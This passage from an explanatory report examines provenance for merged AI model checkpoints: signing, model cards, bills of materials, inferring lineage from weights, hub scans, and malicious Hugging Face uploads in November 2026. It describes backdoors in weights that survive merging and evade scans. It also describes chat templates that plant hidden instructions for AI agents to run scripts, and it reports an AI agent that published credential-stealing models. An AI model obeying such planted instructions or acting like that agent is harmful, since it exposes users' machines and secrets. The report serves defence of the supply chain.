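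*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, also covers signed claims about how a publisher made a model and about properties such as its benchmark scores. The signature shows who made the claim, but the claim could still be false. CoSAI's remedy is to stop trusting anyone who makes false claims, which threatens an established company much more than it threatens a new account.

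A model usually consists of several files, so CoSAI recommends signing a list of all their hashes. If a publisher signed only the weights, someone could replace the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the model's input text, and the signature would still be valid. CoSAI also recommends signing as early as possible, because a signature added at upload would not reveal that an insider had altered the model between training and upload. Even an early signature protects users only if nobody has compromised the training computers, an assumption that Google (2025) states in its case for model signing.

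Software package registries have already run into these limits. Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a registry's signature shows only that a file matches what someone uploaded. A release uploaded with a stolen access token gets the same signature as a genuine one.

Some registries also store attestations, signed statements about where a release came from. When attackers compromised the Python package Ultralytics in December 2024, their first malicious releases came out of the project's own release process and had valid attestations. They uploaded later releases with a leaked token, and those had no attestations. This difference helped investigators work out what had happened, but anyone who checked the attestations on the first releases would have been reassured.

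### Who signs models

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. Its developers describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). NVIDIA uses OMS to sign all NVIDIA-hosted models in its NGC catalogue.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets. When someone uploads a model, the hub automatically signs it under the uploader's login identity, and a public log records the event. This makes signing easy for publishers, but the signature shows only which account uploaded the model.

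Hugging Face, the largest hub, offers a more general method. Publishers can use a tool called GPG to sign each commit, which is a saved change to a repository. According to Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*, the commit gets a "Verified" badge if the signature matches a key that the publisher has added to their account. Without a signature, anyone allowed to upload to a repository can put another person's name on a commit. The badge rules out that kind of impersonation, but an attacker could also get one by adding a key to a new account.

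In June 2026, Hugging Face added a way for automated systems to publish models to its hub without storing an access token that an attacker could steal (*Changelog*, 2026). In July 2026, the menu of security features on its *Malware Scanning* page did not list OMS.

Publishers can still sign their own models, as Cohere does for all its Command models on Hugging Face (*Securing AI supply chains*, 2025). NVIDIA has bought Hugging Face, according to Stokel-Walker, so NVIDIA's signing practice could spread there. For now, someone who wants a dozen fine-tuned checkpoints from small publishers will probably find few with a signature that covers every file.

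### What model cards leave out

Publishers on Hugging Face describe a model in its model card, a text file in the repository. One field names the base model, and for a merge it can list several parents (Hugging Face, *Model Cards*). The entries are repository names, so they don't record which version of each parent the maker used or the merge coefficients. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the field is optional and nobody verifies it.

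Some people also publish the merge recipe, which gives the method, the parent models and the coefficients. If the recipe pins each parent's version, anyone can repeat the merge and check that it produces the same model, apart from small rounding differences. For DARE, they would also need to know which changes the method randomly deleted. Fine-tuning is much harder to check this way, because the publisher would have to release the training data and the person checking would need enough computing power to repeat the run.

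Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60% of models on the hub don't document their parentage. If someone picked three parents at random, the chance that all three had documented parentage would be at most 0.4³, or 6.4%. People who choose carefully can do better, but even one undocumented parent leaves a gap in the merged model's history.

Model cards don't always say where a model came from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of models had a card. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analyzed more than 800,000 models and found that about 60% had either no card or one with no useful information about the model's origin. The informative cards often named only the original base model and left out any checkpoints in between. The researchers checked 500 cards by hand and estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the immediate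 parent.

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models. More than half of the entries for licence and for reuse method (such as fine-tuning or merging) were empty. They trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from each model's configuration file and tags. This raised the number of traceable reuse chains from 31,795 to 131,788, and many merges that had seemed isolated turned out to be steps in longer chains. These predictions are useful for studying the hub as a whole, but they are weaker evidence about a particular checkpoint than a record from its maker.

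Declared parents can also be wrong. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) compared the weights of models on the hub with those of their declared parents and found that 2 of 101 labels named an apparently unrelated model. Other labels named a related model when a different one was a much closer match. For example, eight training runs listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent, but their weights were about 100 times closer to Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Ritch doesn't claim that these labels are definitely wrong. The 101 labels weren't a random sample, so 2% isn't an estimate for the whole hub.

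### Bills of materials and official advice

A software bill of materials is a structured list of a program's components, so users can quickly check whether they depend on a faulty one. In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed on minimum contents for an AI version (ANSSI, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). These include hashes, dependencies and model lineage, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). They also cover how a developer produced each model's weights (Infosecurity Magazine, *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*), which for a merged model would presumably mean the recipe.

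SecurityWeek reports that the agencies say these elements "are not mandatory". In July, CISA released a separate update for software in general, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Its new fields include a hash for each component and a signature from the document's author, according to the Australian cybersecurity agency, ASD's ACSC (2026).

A bill of materials for a merge would improve on a list of repository names because its hashes would identify the exact parents. It would still depend on what the maker knew and chose to disclose. Ajibode and colleagues argue that such standards will remain theoretical until there is a reliable way to recover the missing information.

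Agencies from eight countries, including the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, have also issued joint advice on AI supply chains (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*), dated 6 March 2026 (NCSC-NZ, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, 2026). According to TechInformed, the advice recommends using verified versions of models and checking them with hashes, checksums and digital signatures. This would protect users from altered copies, but not from a backdoor in the version they meant to download.

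### Inferring ancestry from weights

Weights can reveal part of a model's history even if its maker documented nothing. Take the toy merge of checkpoints A and B, whose task vectors were (+0.4, 0, −0.2) and (−0.2, +0.6, +0.2). The merged model differs from the base by (+0.1, +0.3, 0). Someone who has all four models but doesn't know the coefficients can work them out:

1. Only B changed the second weight. The merged model has 0.3 of B's 0.6, so B's coefficient is 0.5.
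2. B therefore contributes 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1 to the first weight. The total is +0.1, so A must contribute +0.2, which is half of its 0.4. A's coefficient is also 0.5.
3. The third weight is a check. The contributions are −0.1 and +0.1, which add up to 0 as they should.

Bin Adil and Aamir do the same for real models by sampling about half a million weights of each type and finding the coefficients that fit best. On Monarch-7B, a merge of three checkpoints with published coefficients of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Their tool still classified the evidence of a merge as ambiguous, partly because two of the parents' task vectors were almost identical.

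The method needs a list of possible parents. If the list for the toy merge contained only A, the best fit would give A a coefficient of 0.2 instead of 0.5 and leave most of the change unexplained. The researchers saw a similar problem with AlphaMonarch-7B, a descendant of Monarch-7B. When the list omitted its immediate parent, the tool gave one of its grandparents a coefficient of 0.44, which reflected shared ancestry rather than how the model was made.

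Weight similarity alone doesn't identify a merged model's parents, because all lightly fine-tuned descendants of a base model have similar weights. In a comparison of methods for measuring this similarity, *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that one basic measure gave a merged model a score of about 0.999 with each of its three parents. A checkpoint from the same base that wasn't used in the merge would probably have scored nearly as high.

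Ritch's method measures the distance between two models as an angle, from 0 for equivalent models to about 1.57 for unrelated ones. An equal merge of two related models was about 0.14 from each parent. When the merge used DARE and deleted 90% of the changes, the distance rose to about 0.8, still well below that of unrelated models. Tested on 83 known parent-child pairs, the method missed only one, in which developers had made a small model by cutting down a larger one and then training it extensively. Comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion weights with each other would cost about $30 in computing, not counting the time to download them, so a hub could afford to run these checks widely.

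Ritch's distance is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which model came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for the order, based on which of two checkpoints looks more like a parent from which others branched. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes a different test, which detects false claims of descent. It scored 0.977 on a family of Llama 3 models, where guessing would score 0.5.

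Ancestry tests can also work without access to the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes sending the same prompts to two models and checking whether their answers match more often than those of unrelated models. But answers can also match for other reasons, such as one model having learned to imitate the other. In Ritch's tests, an output-based method rated independent models from the same laboratory as more alike than models from different laboratories. Comparing weights separates these cases better. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) distinguished a model's descendants from its imitators perfectly on their benchmarks.

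Most of these tests assume that nobody has tried to disguise a checkpoint's origin. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that rearranging a network's units defeats most of the signals their tool uses. This is less of a problem for merging, because a checkpoint with rearranged units would usually ruin the merge. An attacker who wants people to merge a checkpoint therefore has a reason to leave its descent from the base model visible. But this descent doesn't show that the checkpoint is safe, since the attackers in the merging experiments fine-tuned the same base model as everyone else.

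### Following one merge through the records

Suppose someone publishes a merge called Trio. It combines three checkpoints, Maths, Code and Chat, with coefficients of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A company made Maths and an individual made Code. An anonymous account made Chat by averaging two fine-tuned checkpoints. One of those two, called Helper, had a backdoor, and its owner has since deleted that checkpoint.

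| Model | Who published it? | Has it changed? | What did its maker build it from? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trio | Its maker's signature | The signature covers every file | The recipe names Maths, Code and Chat |
| Maths | The company's signature | The signature covers every file | A signed statement names the base model |
| Code | Only an account name | Trio's recipe includes its hash | The card names the base model |
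| Chat | Only an account name | Trio's recipe gives no version or hash | The card names the base model but not Helper |

A careful user starts with Trio. Its signature is valid, and comparing the weights gives coefficients of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the recipe is accurate. The company's signature is valid for the files of Maths but not for Trio, whose different weights give it a different hash, so only the recipe connects Trio to Maths.

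The records for Code are weaker because nobody has confirmed who owns the account. The user can at least check that the file is the one Trio's maker used, and comparing the weights confirms that it descends from the base model.

The records of Trio's origins are incomplete at Chat. Trio's recipe doesn't pin a version of Chat, so Chat's owner could have replaced the files since the merge. Fitting the coefficients would probably expose a large change, but it can't reveal Helper. Chat does descend from the base model, as its card states, and nothing in the records would lead the user to consider Helper as a possible parent. Even if the user suspected Helper, they might not find a copy to compare.

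Trio's maker signed an accurate recipe and didn't know about Helper, but Trio still contains Helper's task vector at a coefficient of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. In the experiments with ten-checkpoint merges, some backdoors worked almost every time at a coefficient of 0.1, while others almost disappeared.

### What the hub's scans look for

Hugging Face also runs an antivirus program on every file in a repository each time someone changes the repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reports, citing Hugging Face's documentation, that the scan only covers files up to 2 gigabytes, but the July 2026 version of the *Malware Scanning* page mentions no limit. Such a limit would exempt many of the files that hold large models' weights.

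Other scans check files in formats that can run code when a user opens them. For pickle files, long used to store model weights, the hub lists the program components that each file tries to load, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes. The security companies JFrog and Protect AI provide further scans for malicious code and known exploits. All these scans look for harmful files or code, so a checkpoint with a learned backdoor can pass them all.

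### The attacks of November 2026

On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. They had 2,428 downloads by the next day, as Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. The number of people affected is unknown because one person can download a model several times, and downloading it doesn't necessarily infect a computer.

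Two of the models had a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that software for running models ignores. Their chat templates made the model output a request for users to run a command that would unpack the program. In the other three, when a user's message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a hidden instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script.

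To a user, those three models would look much like backdoored ones, since they behaved normally until a particular phrase appeared. But the harmful behaviour came from the template, so replacing the template would remove it without changing any weights. The merge formula uses only the weights, so merging would not carry over the hidden Windows program. A harmful template could still reach a merged model if the person merging copied it from a parent.

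The scan found about one malicious repository in 655,000. This rate doesn't show how common backdoors are, because the harm Malspark found was in templates and appended bytes. The scan would have counted a checkpoint with a learned backdoor and a harmless template as clean.

Pinning would have only partly protected users from this attack. According to KIberblick, the makers of the two models with the hidden program uploaded them on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates, then replaced these with malicious ones on the 26th. Someone who had pinned an earlier version would have avoided the malicious template, but their file would still have contained the hidden program.

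Two days before the scan, JFrog found fake models that an AI agent had published to steal passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the models' code ran when a user loaded the model with a setting that allows custom code. One of the fakes contained no weights, and the hub showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

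Neither incident involved a backdoor in learned weights, so neither is a confirmed case of a backdoor spreading through merging. The evidence that backdoors can survive a merge comes from checkpoints researchers made for experiments. A real case could easily go unnoticed because the hub's scans don't test for learned behaviour and many models have no record of their parent models. Suspected contamination did spread through public merges, as in the Marcoroni case.

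### Recalling a bad checkpoint

Provenance is most useful after someone discovers a problem. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories that Malspark found, but KIberblick found one of the files still available on another platform, Ollama. The hashes matched, so KIberblick could identify the file without downloading or running it.

Searching for a bad checkpoint's hash won't find merges made from it, because merging changes the weights. Finding them requires a record of each merge's parents or a comparison of weights. If every merge descended from Marcoroni had come with a recipe listing its parents' hashes, a program could have found the affected models, and their makers could have rebuilt them without Marcoroni.

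Lineage also helps with faults that nobody is hiding. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. A user who sees such a model among a merge's parents knows to test for weakened refusals.

Before an attack, provenance mainly helps by reducing the number of people a user has to trust. Someone who merges twelve checkpoints from strangers trusts twelve publishers and everyone who made an undocumented ancestor. If the user accepts only signed checkpoints from two companies that document their sources, an anonymous attacker has to compromise one of those companies or get a bad checkpoint into something those companies use. Both are possible, as the Ultralytics attack and the invented Chat checkpoint illustrate, but harder than uploading a file to a public hub.

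Such a rule leaves far fewer checkpoints to choose from. Because the hub has so little documentation, a strict rule would exclude a large share of benign models, including some that would have improved the merge. A validation gate can't account for this trade-off, because a checkpoint's score doesn't depend on who published it.
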